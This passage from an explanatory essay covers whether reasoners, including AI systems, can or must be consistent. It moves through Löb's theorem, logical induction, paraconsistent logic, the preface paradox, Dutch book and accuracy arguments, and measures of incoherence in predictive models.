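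Lucas might answer that the machine is supposed to be a copy of him, and that he knows he is consistent. He admitted that people contradict themselves, but regarded this as an occasional malfunction, because people who notice a contradiction give up a belief instead of inferring whatever they like. But a machine could do the same, and someone ready to correct the contradictions he notices may still have others that he will never find. If everything Lucas can prove is the output of a consistent machine, Gödel's second theorem implies that he cannot prove his own consistency. He can still be confident of it, but so could a machine. The theorem therefore allows that we are machines, consistent or not, and rules out only that we are consistent machines that can prove our own consistency.

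### Trusting a successor

A related theorem limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system can prove "if p is provable in this system, then p is true" only for sentences p that it can already prove.

One proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", and we add "p is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system can infer that the original one cannot prove p. This is equivalent to inferring that adding "p is false" leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Adding "p is false" therefore leads to a contradiction, which means the original system can prove p.

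Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), showed that this causes trouble for an agent that builds a successor. Imagine a program that runs a dam and takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe. It could hand over to a faster program with the same rule and the same proof system. It can't predict everything the faster program will do, so it would try to prove in general that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. But Löb's theorem applies because the two programs share a proof system. If the first program could prove this about every action, it could prove that every action was safe, including opening all the gates during a flood. A program whose proofs are reliable can't do that, so it can't approve the successor in this way. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor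 could approve only one with still weaker axioms, and so on.

The same problem arises if the "successor" is the program itself tomorrow, so it also bears on reflective stability. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the problem. It comes from the demand for proof, though, and people usually rely on what is likely, rather than on proof, when they trust a colleague or their own future judgement.

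### Credences about mathematics

Standard probability theory can't handle likelihoods of this kind. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) explains why with a digit of pi. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as likely as anything it follows from. Someone with coherent credences must therefore be as sure of this digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it.

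Nobody has credences like that, and no program could compute them in general. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) proves this for one model of belief, in which an agent gives 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction. This is easy to see if the agent also gives a credence above 0 to everything that isn't a contradiction, because computing its credences would then provide a general test for contradictions, and Church showed that there isn't one. A natural alternative is to start with rough guesses and update them with each new proof, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that the credences can then swing back and forth without settling on reasonable values.

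Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction, a method that requires less than coherence. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. Every day a slow process proves more theorems, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders try to profit from mistakes in those prices. The traders are efficient computer programs, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

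The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Each day, a trader's holdings are valued in every way compatible with the theorems proved so far. The trader has beaten the market if, across all these valuations, its losses never exceed some fixed amount but its profits grow without limit.

Nobody has computed very distant digits of pi, such as the 10¹⁰⁰th. Suppose the reasoner keeps setting a price of 20 cents on the statement that such a digit is a 7. A trader can sell the reasoner ten of these shares, each about a different digit, for $2. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader will eventually pay out about $1 and keep the other $1. The trader could repeat this forever by staking only part of its money and waiting for old bets to settle, so a reasoner that satisfies the criterion must lower the price. If the price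 fell to 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. Over time the price therefore approaches 10 cents, provided that no efficient program can predict the digits any better.

The prices also become more consistent with one another before anyone knows the answer. Exactly one of the ten possible values of a digit is correct, so if the ten prices added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share in each and be sure of a 10-cent profit.

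Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy the criterion. It lists the efficient traders, gradually lets more of them trade, limits each one's budget, and combines their orders. Then it looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist if the orders change smoothly with the prices. When a share has too many buyers, the algorithm can raise its price until they stop buying or the price reaches a dollar, where buying can no longer make a profit.

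However, the credences are coherent only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. On any particular day they may be badly incoherent. Even if the prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, the criterion would still hold, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches for prices by trying combinations, and just 100 statements with ten possible prices each have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical" and add that it doesn't make decisions, not even about what to think about next.

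A computable reasoner can meet the logical induction criterion, which is weaker than coherence. Dutch book arguments normally treat any incoherence as a failure, but this criterion rules out only incoherence that an efficient opponent could find and exploit without limit. A reasoner that meets it can also have some trust in itself. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic can't prove that its axioms are consistent, but it learns to expect that no proof of any given length will contain a contradiction. It also learns to trust its future credences more than its present ones, which would be hard for a reasoner that insisted on proof.

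### Saying "I don't know"

Consistency can also mean giving the same answer when a question is reworded. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) uses the term "consistent reasoning" for the ability to handle differently phrased versions of the same task, such as "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?". Its main claim is that on some problems, including some in basic arithmetic, any AI that reasons consistently and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, while an AI that doesn't reason consistently can be right on all the same problems. An AI that reasons consistently and is never wrong must therefore be able to say "I don't know".

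An example with computer programs makes the result less strange. Suppose a system must always say whether a number is 0 or 1. This is easy if it sees only the numerals "0" and "1". But someone could also describe the number as "1 if this program ever stops, and 0 if it doesn't". Each such question is equivalent to an easy one, since the number is still either 0 or 1. To answer them all correctly, though, the system would have to determine, for any program, whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. A system that always answers must therefore be wrong about some of these questions. In fact, it must be wrong about infinitely many, because a list of exceptions could correct a finite number of mistakes and give the general method that Turing ruled out.

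The claim depends on the strong assumptions that the system has to answer every question and handle every equivalent wording, however contrived. Even then, "infinitely often" might mean once in a billion questions. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* also places consistent reasoning at the core of human intelligence, and concludes that an AI with human-like intelligence must be fallible in a human-like way. But people have this ability only in part. They can tell that two ways of asking the time are equivalent, but often can't tell that two descriptions of a number are. So the result applies to a degree of consistency that people don't have, and it doesn't show that an AI would need that much to be as intelligent as they are.

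A system can stay consistent by saying "I don't know", because consistency doesn't require an opinion on everything. In Dietrich and colleagues' terms, its beliefs can be consistent without being complete. A system that always said "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be useless, so the hard part is deciding when to say it. In the example, a system could run each program for a million steps, answer "1" if the program stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never make a mistake, and with more time it could answer more of the questions.

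## Does one contradiction spoil everything a reasoner believes?

If no finite reasoner can find all its contradictions, most will have to live with some. Classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, makes this look disastrous, because any statement whatsoever follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this property explosion. Suppose someone believes both that the shop is open and that it isn't. Four lines take her from there to flying pigs:

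1. The shop is open. (She believes this.)
2. The shop is not open. (She believes this too.)
3. Either the shop is open or pigs can fly. (From line 1, since an "or" statement is true if at least one side is.)
4. Pigs can fly. (From lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out the shop's being open.)

People make the inference in line 4 all the time. A detective who knows that either the butler or the cook did it, and then clears the butler, concludes that the cook did it. But the claim about pigs was chosen arbitrarily, so the same four lines could also be used to prove that pigs can't fly.

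Nobody comes to believe everything because of one contradiction. As Hoek points out, that would happen only if a person combined all her beliefs and also believed everything that followed from them, and real people do neither.

### Implication is not inference

Gilbert Harman argued that logic describes what follows from what, not what we should believe. Suppose someone believes that the shop is open, and that its lights are on whenever it is open. It follows that the lights are on. But if she walks past and sees a dark window, she should give up one of her original beliefs rather than conclude that the lights are on. Similarly, her contradictory beliefs about the shop do imply that pigs fly, but that gives her no reason to believe it. Harman also thought that people have no reason to clutter their minds with pointless consequences, and line 3 is an example.

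Johnston (2022) argues in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* that if people were entitled to draw every conclusion that classical logic allows, anyone with inconsistent beliefs would be entitled to believe anything. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1974) gives the example of the liar's paradox, "this sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. He says that people usually end up laughing at it, and that they reject the deduction but keep all their axioms.

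This explains why people don't infer everything from a contradiction, but not how they should reason when their beliefs conflict. A program that applies rules of inference mechanically will accept a bad deduction unless someone designs it not to.

### Changing the logic

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply everything. The philosopher Graham Priest published a simple one in 1979. Each statement has one of three values: true, false, or both. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves "both" unchanged. An "or" statement takes the higher value of its two sides, where true ranks highest, then "both", then false. An inference is valid if its conclusion is true or "both" whenever each premise is true or "both".

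Now let "the shop is open" be both, and "pigs can fly" be false.

| Line of the proof | Value |
|---|---|
| 1. The shop is open | both |
| 2. The shop is not open | both |
| 3. Either the shop is open or pigs can fly | both |
| 4. Pigs can fly | false |

The step to line 4 is invalid because the first three lines are all at least partly true, while line 4 is simply false. That step used line 2 to rule out that the shop is open, but if a statement can be both true and false, the truth of its negation doesn't rule it out.

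But the detective needs this step to conclude that the cook did it, and Priest's logic doesn't allow it even if nothing in the case is contradictory. Priest answers that reasoners can still use the step unless they see signs of a contradiction. That seems sensible, but they then have to judge where their contradictions are likely to be.

Priest believes that some contradictions are true, including the liar sentence. People who disagree with him can still use his logic, for example by taking "both" to mean that their sources support a statement and also its negation.

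### Withdrawing a belief

A reasoner can also keep classical logic and give up a premise. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle wrote a program called a truth maintenance system, which records the reasons for each of its beliefs. Suppose the program assumes that today is Tuesday and that the shop opens on Tuesdays. It concludes that the shop is open and, because it is Tuesday, that the bins go out tonight. Then it learns that the shop is shut. It traces the contradiction back to its assumptions and withdraws one of them, say that today is Tuesday. It also withdraws the conclusion about the bins, unless it has another reason for it. It keeps the beliefs that don't depend on the day, such as where the shop is.

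Logic doesn't determine which assumption to give up. The shop might have changed its hours, or the report that it was shut might be wrong. Some programs rank their assumptions by reliability and drop the least reliable one, but only after they derive a contradiction.

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed general rules for revising beliefs. Roughly, a rational agent accepts the new belief, ends up with a consistent set if the new belief is itself consistent, and gives up no more than it has to. Their theory assumes that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so the only inconsistent state it allows is one in which the agent believes every statement. Someone with contradictory beliefs about a shop's opening hours would therefore be in the same state as someone with contradictory beliefs about arithmetic. Later theories avoid this by starting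 from a short list of explicit beliefs and treating the rest as conclusions drawn from it.

Truth maintenance also seems to challenge Broome's view that reasoning can only add attitudes. The program removes beliefs by following a record of the reasons for them, which looks a lot like reasoning. But it can repair only the contradictions it finds, and checking for all of them would take far too long.

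### Keeping beliefs apart

In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis recalls that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs were contradictory, but he didn't believe everything as a result. He didn't even believe the single statement that combined all three, because the belief about the street guided him in some situations and the belief about the railway in others. When he noticed the contradiction, he decided that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

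This is fragmentation, in which a mind stores its beliefs in separate groups. Each group is consistent, and different groups guide behaviour in different situations. Johnston reports that the philosopher Seth Yalcin compares a fragmented mind to an atlas. Each map has to be consistent to be useful, but two maps can disagree, and many facts appear on both. Unlike Davidson's divided mind, fragmentation doesn't require a wish in one part of the mind to cause a belief in another.

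The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give an example that involves no contradiction. If you ask Jack who Beatrice Ogden is, he says that she lives in apartment 2H, but if you ask him who lives in apartment 2H, he can't tell you. Whether the belief is available to him depends on the question.

Hoek objects that fragmentation makes people too hard to predict, the problem that led Cherniak to require some consistency. Someone with fragmented beliefs might act on a belief now and on its opposite five minutes later, when a different fragment guides their actions. One could add a rule against contradictions between fragments, but it is hard to see how the mind would enforce it if the fragments were really separate.

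Johnston accepts that beliefs come in groups but denies that people use only one group at a time. Her example is a smoker who has just resolved to quit for the fourth time. His record gives him good reason to think that he will smoke again, but whether he does is up to him, and he has resolved not to. If he thinks only about his record, he may stop seeing the matter as his own choice, but if he ignores it, he may become overconfident and fail to take precautions. Johnston concludes that it can be rational to reason from two groups of beliefs at once, even if they conflict. But it isn't clear that the smoker needs contradictory beliefs. A single belief that he will relapse unless he changes his routine would give him reason to take precautions and still leave the outcome up to him.

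### Do whales have hair?

It is hard to show that someone holds two inconsistent beliefs at the same time, because people who contradict themselves may have changed their minds, guessed, or lied. One well-known study found that people who agreed more with the claim that Princess Diana was murdered also agreed more with the claim that she faked her own death. Later work showed that the correlation arose almost entirely because many people rejected both claims.

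The psychologists Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, looked for inconsistencies in dull general knowledge, where people have little motive to deceive themselves. They ran two preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. In the first, each of 500 American adults answered one of four sets of three questions. The questions in one set were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Half the participants got the questions in that order, and the other half got them in reverse, so that the relevant facts were fresh in their minds when they reached the question about whales and hair. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set with that answer as inconsistent.

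Of the people who got the hard question first, 20.5% gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% of those who got it last. Everyone then saw their three answers together and could ask to change them. People who had been inconsistent were much more likely to ask. Of everyone who asked, about 70% wanted to change an answer that had caused an inconsistency.

Some of these people might only have understood a question differently the second time. The second experiment, with 274 people, therefore added questions designed to cause misunderstandings. For example, many people say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks don't, and that male ducks are ducks. By "all ducks" they probably mean every kind of duck. Among people who gave inconsistent answers to questions like these, 8% blamed their answers and 87% blamed their interpretation of the question. For questions like the ones about whales, 42%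 blamed their answers and 56% blamed their interpretation.

The figure of about 20% is probably too high, since more than half of these people thought they had only read a question differently. By a stricter standard, 8% of the participants had truly inconsistent beliefs. They gave inconsistent answers to a question set like the one about whales, wanted to change something, and said that their original answer had been wrong. But this figure comes from a single set of three questions, and everyone has beliefs about thousands of other subjects, so it would be surprising if anyone had no inconsistent beliefs.

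Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragmentation explains their results. A mind that sorted its beliefs by topic would presumably keep its beliefs about whales and mammals together, and if each belief were its own fragment, fragmentation would explain nothing. They suggest instead that an unchecked memory is normally inconsistent, and that people become consistent only where they happen to think of the relevant beliefs together. This is a good objection to fragments based on topics, but a weaker one to Elga and Rayo's version, in which what someone believes depends on what a question brings to mind.

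### An author who expects mistakes

People usually correct a contradiction once they notice it, which suggests they regard it as a mistake. But some inconsistencies seem reasonable even after people notice them. In 1965, Makinson described one such case, now called the preface paradox.

Suppose a historian has written a book that makes 300 claims. She has checked each one carefully and is 99% sure of it, and the claims are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another any more likely. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

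$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

She should therefore be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake, and on average a book like this would contain three. So she writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. She now believes 300 claims and also that at least one of them is false, so these 301 beliefs can't all be true.

She could become consistent by dropping some claims, but removing one or two would hardly help. She would have to cut the book to 68 claims to have a better than even chance that everything in it was true. That would mean throwing out 232 claims, about 230 of them true, to get rid of two or three mistakes. She could instead delete the sentence in the preface and believe that she had made no mistakes, but she knows there is only a 5% chance of that.

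The independence of the claims matters. If they all came from one archive and were true or false together, there would be a 99% chance that all of them were true, and she would have no reason to expect a mistake. In most books, the claims are only partly independent.

Her credences of 0.99 in each claim and about 0.05 in all of them together obey the laws of probability, so nobody could make a Dutch book against her. Some philosophers conclude that we should talk only about credences and stop asking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. That would avoid the paradox, but people can't attach a number to everything they rely on, and they need to take most of it for granted when they act.

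It seems better to give up the rule that anyone who believes two claims should also believe the single claim that joins them, because each added claim brings a little more risk of error. If the historian joins ten of her claims, the combined claim still has a 90% chance of being true, which is good enough for many purposes. If she joins all 300, it is almost certainly false. She can decline to join them while being aware of them all, so she doesn't need to keep her beliefs in separate fragments. By Worsnip's test she isn't incoherent, since she can see the whole set and feel no urge to drop any of it.

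### Minsky and the cost of insisting on consistency

Minsky thought AI researchers had done great damage by insisting on consistency. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, he denied that consistency was necessary, or even desirable, in a developing intelligent system. He thought the important thing was how the system handled conflicts and learned from its mistakes.

One of Minsky's examples is nearness. If A is near B and B is near C, then A is usually near C. This rule is useful for finding a bakery, but if you apply it enough times, it implies that everywhere is near everywhere else. Minsky didn't think we should give up the concept just because nobody could find satisfactory axioms for it. People stop applying the rule after a few steps. Each step adds a small error, and joining the historian's claims goes wrong for much the same reason.

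Minsky also complained that adding an axiom to a logical system can add conclusions but never remove them. A robot that must prove no car is coming will never cross the road, because it can't rule out a car racing around the corner. People look both ways and go if they see nothing. His criticism was fair at the time, but logicians soon developed systems in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. A robot using such a system can assume the road is clear until it detects a car. These systems needn't contain any contradictions, so Minsky's example shows that a reasoner must be able to change its mind, but not that it must be inconsistent.

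His claim that consistent systems are likely to be too weak faces a similar difficulty. Gödel showed that a consistent system that can do arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. An inconsistent system can prove more, but the extra proofs are worthless unless something stops the contradiction from making every statement provable.

Minsky later put the point more cautiously. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had called inconsistency "an unavoidable bug" and suspected that Minsky saw it as a sign of power. In an online reply, *Re: Minds, machines, and Godel* (1991), Minsky agreed that it seemed unavoidable and said he hadn't meant it was a virtue in itself. He thought that the ability to reflect on one's own thinking might be indispensable for making discoveries, and was worth the risk of contradictions like the one that ruined Frege's system. In *Logical vs. Analogical* he called consistency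 a proper long-term concern, but one that AI was still too immature to pursue.

### Does intelligence imply contradiction?

In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, the mathematician Frosini (2009) makes the bolder claim that any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory. He measures an entity's intelligence by how long it survives in a suitable test, such as a game. He calls an entity contradictory if it acts differently on two occasions that look identical to some observer.

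To see how his proof works, imagine an observer who can distinguish only three states of an animal and four states of its surroundings. That makes 12 combinations, so if the animal lives for 14 moments, the observer must see at least one combination twice. Suppose the animal always did the same thing in the same combination, and its surroundings were equally regular. Then whatever happened between the two occasions would repeat forever, and the animal would never die. Since it does die, it must at some point have acted differently in a combination the observer had seen before.

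The proof is correct, but it has little to do with contradictory beliefs. An animal that changed its behaviour for an excellent reason would count as contradictory if the observer couldn't see the reason. Frosini accepts this because he thinks intelligence and contradiction exist only relative to an observer. Dying also counts as acting differently, so a clock that ticked in the same way for years and then wore out would satisfy the theorem, even though it contradicted itself only by stopping. Frosini answers a similar objection about a pendulum by saying that a human observer would imagine how easily one could stop it, and so would rate its intelligence as low. But the theorem holds for any observer, including one who only watches the clock.

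He also ran simulations. In one, each of 1,000 players met the same 20 people and either cooperated with or tried to exploit each of them. About half the players changed their approach at some point, which made them contradictory by his definition. He ran the simulation 100 times, and a player who had changed won every time. But this doesn't show that changing at random is a good strategy. Players who never changed could get only two scores, one for always cooperating and one for never cooperating. The hundreds who changed at random got many different scores, so the luckiest of them won, and the unluckiest would normally have come last.

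### What separation costs

Researchers who want to base AI on logic can accept that contradictions are common and that a mind can stop them from spreading, and still object that doing so limits what the mind can work out. Suppose Lewis had come out of the station and wanted to walk towards the east end of Nassau Street. To work out which way to turn, he would have needed his beliefs about both the railway and the street. He couldn't have worked it out if he kept those beliefs apart, but combining them would have produced a contradiction, and his answer would have depended on which belief he happened to use.

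Separating beliefs also blocks inferences between those that don't conflict, which is how microbiologists before Fleming missed penicillin. It can't protect people from bad conclusions without also keeping them from good ones, and they can't tell in advance which good ones they will miss.

This is a strong objection to treating inconsistency as harmless, but it doesn't require all of a person's beliefs to be consistent. Johnston gives the example of picking up inconsistent beliefs about welding during a lecture. A welder should sort them out before starting work, but someone who will never weld has no reason to.

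## Does inconsistency make an agent defeat its own ends?

A welder needs consistent beliefs about welding because those beliefs guide what he does. Decision theorists argue more generally that an agent with incoherent credences or circular preferences can end up with a result that is worse, by its own values, than another it could have had. Inconsistency would then be self-defeating, whatever the agent wanted. The standard examples involve bets and trades, but the argument applies to any choice with an uncertain result, such as leaving home without an umbrella.

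### A sure loss on the weather

Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 as well. A bookmaker offers her two tickets, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A 0.6 chance of a dollar is worth 60 cents on average, so by her probabilities 60 cents is a fair price for each ticket. She buys both for $1.20. Only one ticket pays, so she gets a dollar back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both her probabilities were 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents, and she would owe him a dollar.

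The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned this danger in passing in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the argument in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if someone's betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose prices obey the laws. If every price is fair by her coherent credences, her average gain from each bet is zero, and so is her average gain from all of them together. The bets therefore can't leave her with a loss in every possible outcome.

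### Refusing to bet

The forecaster can avoid the loss by not betting, and people often have good reasons to refuse bets they consider fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because he would have to walk home if he lost both. A Dutch book works only on someone who is willing to take together all the bets she would take separately.

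Incoherent credences can also lead to a sure gain. If someone offers to buy both tickets from the forecaster at 60 cents each, she collects $1.20 and pays out only a dollar. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book, and it seems to offset the sure loss from the Dutch book. He answers by assuming that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as exactly fair ones. A forecaster with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then make the same gain, because she would sell for 60 cents a ticket she thinks is worth 50, but she would not accept the bets that guarantee a loss.

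A harder problem is that some incoherent credences seem reasonable. Suppose a student knows that a mathematical statement is either provable or refutable, but has no idea which, and gives it a credence of 0.5. If it is provable, the laws of probability require a credence of 1. A bookmaker who knows the proof could buy a dollar ticket on the statement from her for 50 cents and be sure of collecting the dollar. If she had to name a price, she could avoid a sure loss only by correctly guessing 0 or 1, and neither number would reflect her evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion for credences about mathematics allows credences like hers.

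Many philosophers therefore think that the Dutch book reveals a fault in how the forecaster values things, whether or not she ever loses money. She values the pair of tickets at $1.20 if she adds up their prices, and at $1 if she notices that exactly one will pay. Ramsey wrote that such a person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". She is like the patient who accepts an operation under one description and refuses it under another. But the fault comes from her credences together with her use of them to price bets, so someone who had the same credences but never used them to value anything wouldn't have it.

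### Closer to the truth whatever the weather

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument for coherence that doesn't rely on betting. He argued that incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be. If a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the error of a credence can be measured by the square of its distance from the right number.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Total error if it rains | Total error if it stays dry |
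|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The forecaster would therefore be more accurate with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, and she can know this without knowing anything about the weather. De Finetti had already shown in general that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a smaller squared error in every possible case, and that no alternative to coherent credences has this advantage over them.

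We can see why by plotting the credence in rain along one axis and the credence in no rain along the other. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these points. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the path between the two meets the line at a right angle. These two points therefore form a right-angled triangle with either truth. The longest side runs from (0.6, 0.6) to the truth, so (0.6, 0.6) is farther from the truth than (0.5, 0.5) whether or not it rains.

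The argument depends on how we measure error. If we use the plain distance instead of its square, both forecasters have a total error of 1 in either case, and coherence has no advantage. Defenders of squared error reply that plain distance rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure of rain would expect the smallest error if she claimed to be certain. With squared error, she would expect the smallest error if she stuck to 0.7. This is a good reason to prefer squared error, though it assumes that a measure of accuracy shouldn't give people a reason to change their credences without new evidence.

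Even with squared error, coherent credences aren't always better than incoherent ones. Consider an incoherent forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Only coherent forecasters whose credence in rain is between about 0.49 and 0.51 are sure to have a lower error. If it stays dry, a coherent forecaster with 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain has an error of 1.62, about three times the incoherent forecaster's.

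### Disagreeing with one's future self

Credences can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain on Saturday is 0.6. On Friday she will see a satellite report, which she thinks is equally likely to look wet or dry. If it looks wet, she will raise her credence to 0.8, and if it looks dry, she will lower it to 0.2. The average of these two credences is 0.5, so she expects to be less confident of rain, on average, than she is now.

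A bookmaker can exploit this with three trades, each at a price she considers fair at the time. The table shows her gains and losses in cents.

| What happens | Report looks wet | Report looks dry |
|---|---|---|
| Today she buys a ticket that pays $1 if it rains | −60 | −60 |
| Today she sells a promise to pay, on Friday, whatever she then thinks such a ticket is worth | +50 | +50 |
| On Friday she keeps the promise | −80 | −20 |
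| On Friday she sells a ticket that pays $1 if it rains | +80 | +20 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

On Saturday the ticket she bought and the ticket she sold cancel out, so she has lost 10 cents whatever the report and the weather. David Lewis devised the original version of this argument. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, worked out how much a bookmaker can take in this way. They compare the agent's current prediction with the average of the predictions it expects to make after learning. Let D be the distance between the two, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the agent must always have enough money to pay out on whatever it has sold, the largest sure loss, as a share of its wealth, is

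$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

In the example, D is 0.1, so the forecaster can lose at most one eleventh of her wealth. If she starts with $1.10, the trades leave her with a dollar, just enough to cover the ticket she sold on Friday. Larger bets would leave her unable to pay. Since D can't exceed 1, no agent can lose more than half its wealth to such a scheme.

The bookmaker has to know in advance how the forecaster will respond to the report. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that if she has no fixed rule for changing her credences, no plan guarantees him a profit.

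An agent can also sensibly disagree with its future credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who ate spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. In a year she will have forgotten, and because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, her credence will be 10%. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night for 99 cents, then buy it back next year for 10 cents. She could prevent this by writing down what she ate. Doubting today that she ate spaghetti would also prevent it, but would be silly. Similarly, someone who has just taken a drug that will make him believe he can fly shouldn't start believing it now. A gap between present and expected future credences is a fault only if the agent expects the change to come from learning rather than from forgetting or confusion.

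### How incoherent is too incoherent?

If no finite reasoner can be fully coherent, it matters how incoherent one is. We can measure this by the sure loss, divided by the size of the bets or something similar, because otherwise a bookmaker could make the loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes. Different ways of dividing can rank people differently. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.6 to both yes and no on one question, and someone else gives 0.51 to both on each of thirty questions. If they buy dollar tickets on every answer at those prices, the forecaster loses 20 cents in total and the other person loses 60. But per pair of tickets, the forecaster loses 20 cents and the other person loses only 2.

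Another measure is the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Reason and colleagues introduce a third for computer models that make predictions and update them on new data. They repeatedly sample new data from the model's own predictions and record how its prediction changes in response. In a coherent model, the changes average zero. Their "incoherence ratio" is the square of the average change divided by the variance of the changes, which measures how much they differ from one another. The Saturday forecaster's credence rises by 0.2 or falls by 0.4. The average change is −0.1, its square is 0.01, and the variance is 0.09, so her ratio is about 0.11. On real datasets, the models they tested had ratios from almost 0 to about 0.9.

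The philosopher Julia Staffel, who has written a theory of degrees of rationality, argues that whether a step towards coherence helps depends on its direction. Suppose the forecaster with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 considers two changes.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Sure loss | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 (now) | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
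| 0.9 and 0.2 | 10 cents | 0.05 | 1.45 |

Both changes halve the sure loss. The first moves her credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones and makes them more accurate whether or not it rains. The second makes them much less accurate if it stays dry. In that case, if she bought only the ticket on rain, she would also lose 90 cents instead of 60.

The direction that guarantees an improvement may not be the best one. If the forecaster had good evidence for a credence of 0.6 in rain but wrote down the wrong credence in no rain by mistake, she should correct only the second number, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. She can do this only if she knows where the mistake came from, and she can't work that out from the numbers alone. With many connected beliefs, even finding the nearest coherent credences is hard, because it is at least as difficult as checking whether the beliefs are consistent.

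### Does more incoherence cost more?

Reason and colleagues tested how incoherence affects a practical decision, which data to collect next. A common method is to pick the data expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. Of the three standard formulas for this, they mainly compared two. Both estimate how uncertain the model will be after seeing the data. One compares this with the uncertainty of the model's current prediction, and the other with the uncertainty of the average prediction it would make after seeing the data. In a coherent model these two predictions are the same, so the formulas always agree. In an incoherent model the average later prediction can depend on which data is being considered, so the formulas may lead to different choices.

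The researchers ran eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial tasks. The two formulas gave different answers on 26% to 80% of the choices, depending on the model. For all eight, the data chosen with the first formula led to worse predictions on average. With a coherent model included for comparison, the two formulas always gave the same answer.

More incoherent models had more distorted estimates of which data would be useful. But the loss from a disagreement between the formulas was unrelated to how incoherent the model was, and depended mainly on how accurate its predictions already were. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet the formulas disagreed on 80% of one model's choices and 26% of the other's, and the loss from each disagreement was nearly nine times as large for the first model.

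In a simpler experiment, an incoherent model using the first formula collected worse data than it would have by choosing at random. With the second formula, the same model did almost as well as an exactly coherent one. So inconsistency can harm an agent even when no bookmaker exploits it. But the harm may depend on how the agent uses its predictions, and changing that can be easier than making the predictions coherent.

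The most accurate models weren't the most coherent either. TabPFN, a program that makes predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate on seven of eight real datasets. On the five datasets that involved sorting cases into categories, its incoherence ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent model that was generally less accurate. These experiments covered only one kind of decision and one round of learning at a time, so they don't show whether the harm from incoherence builds up over a long series of decisions.

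### Paying to go round in a circle

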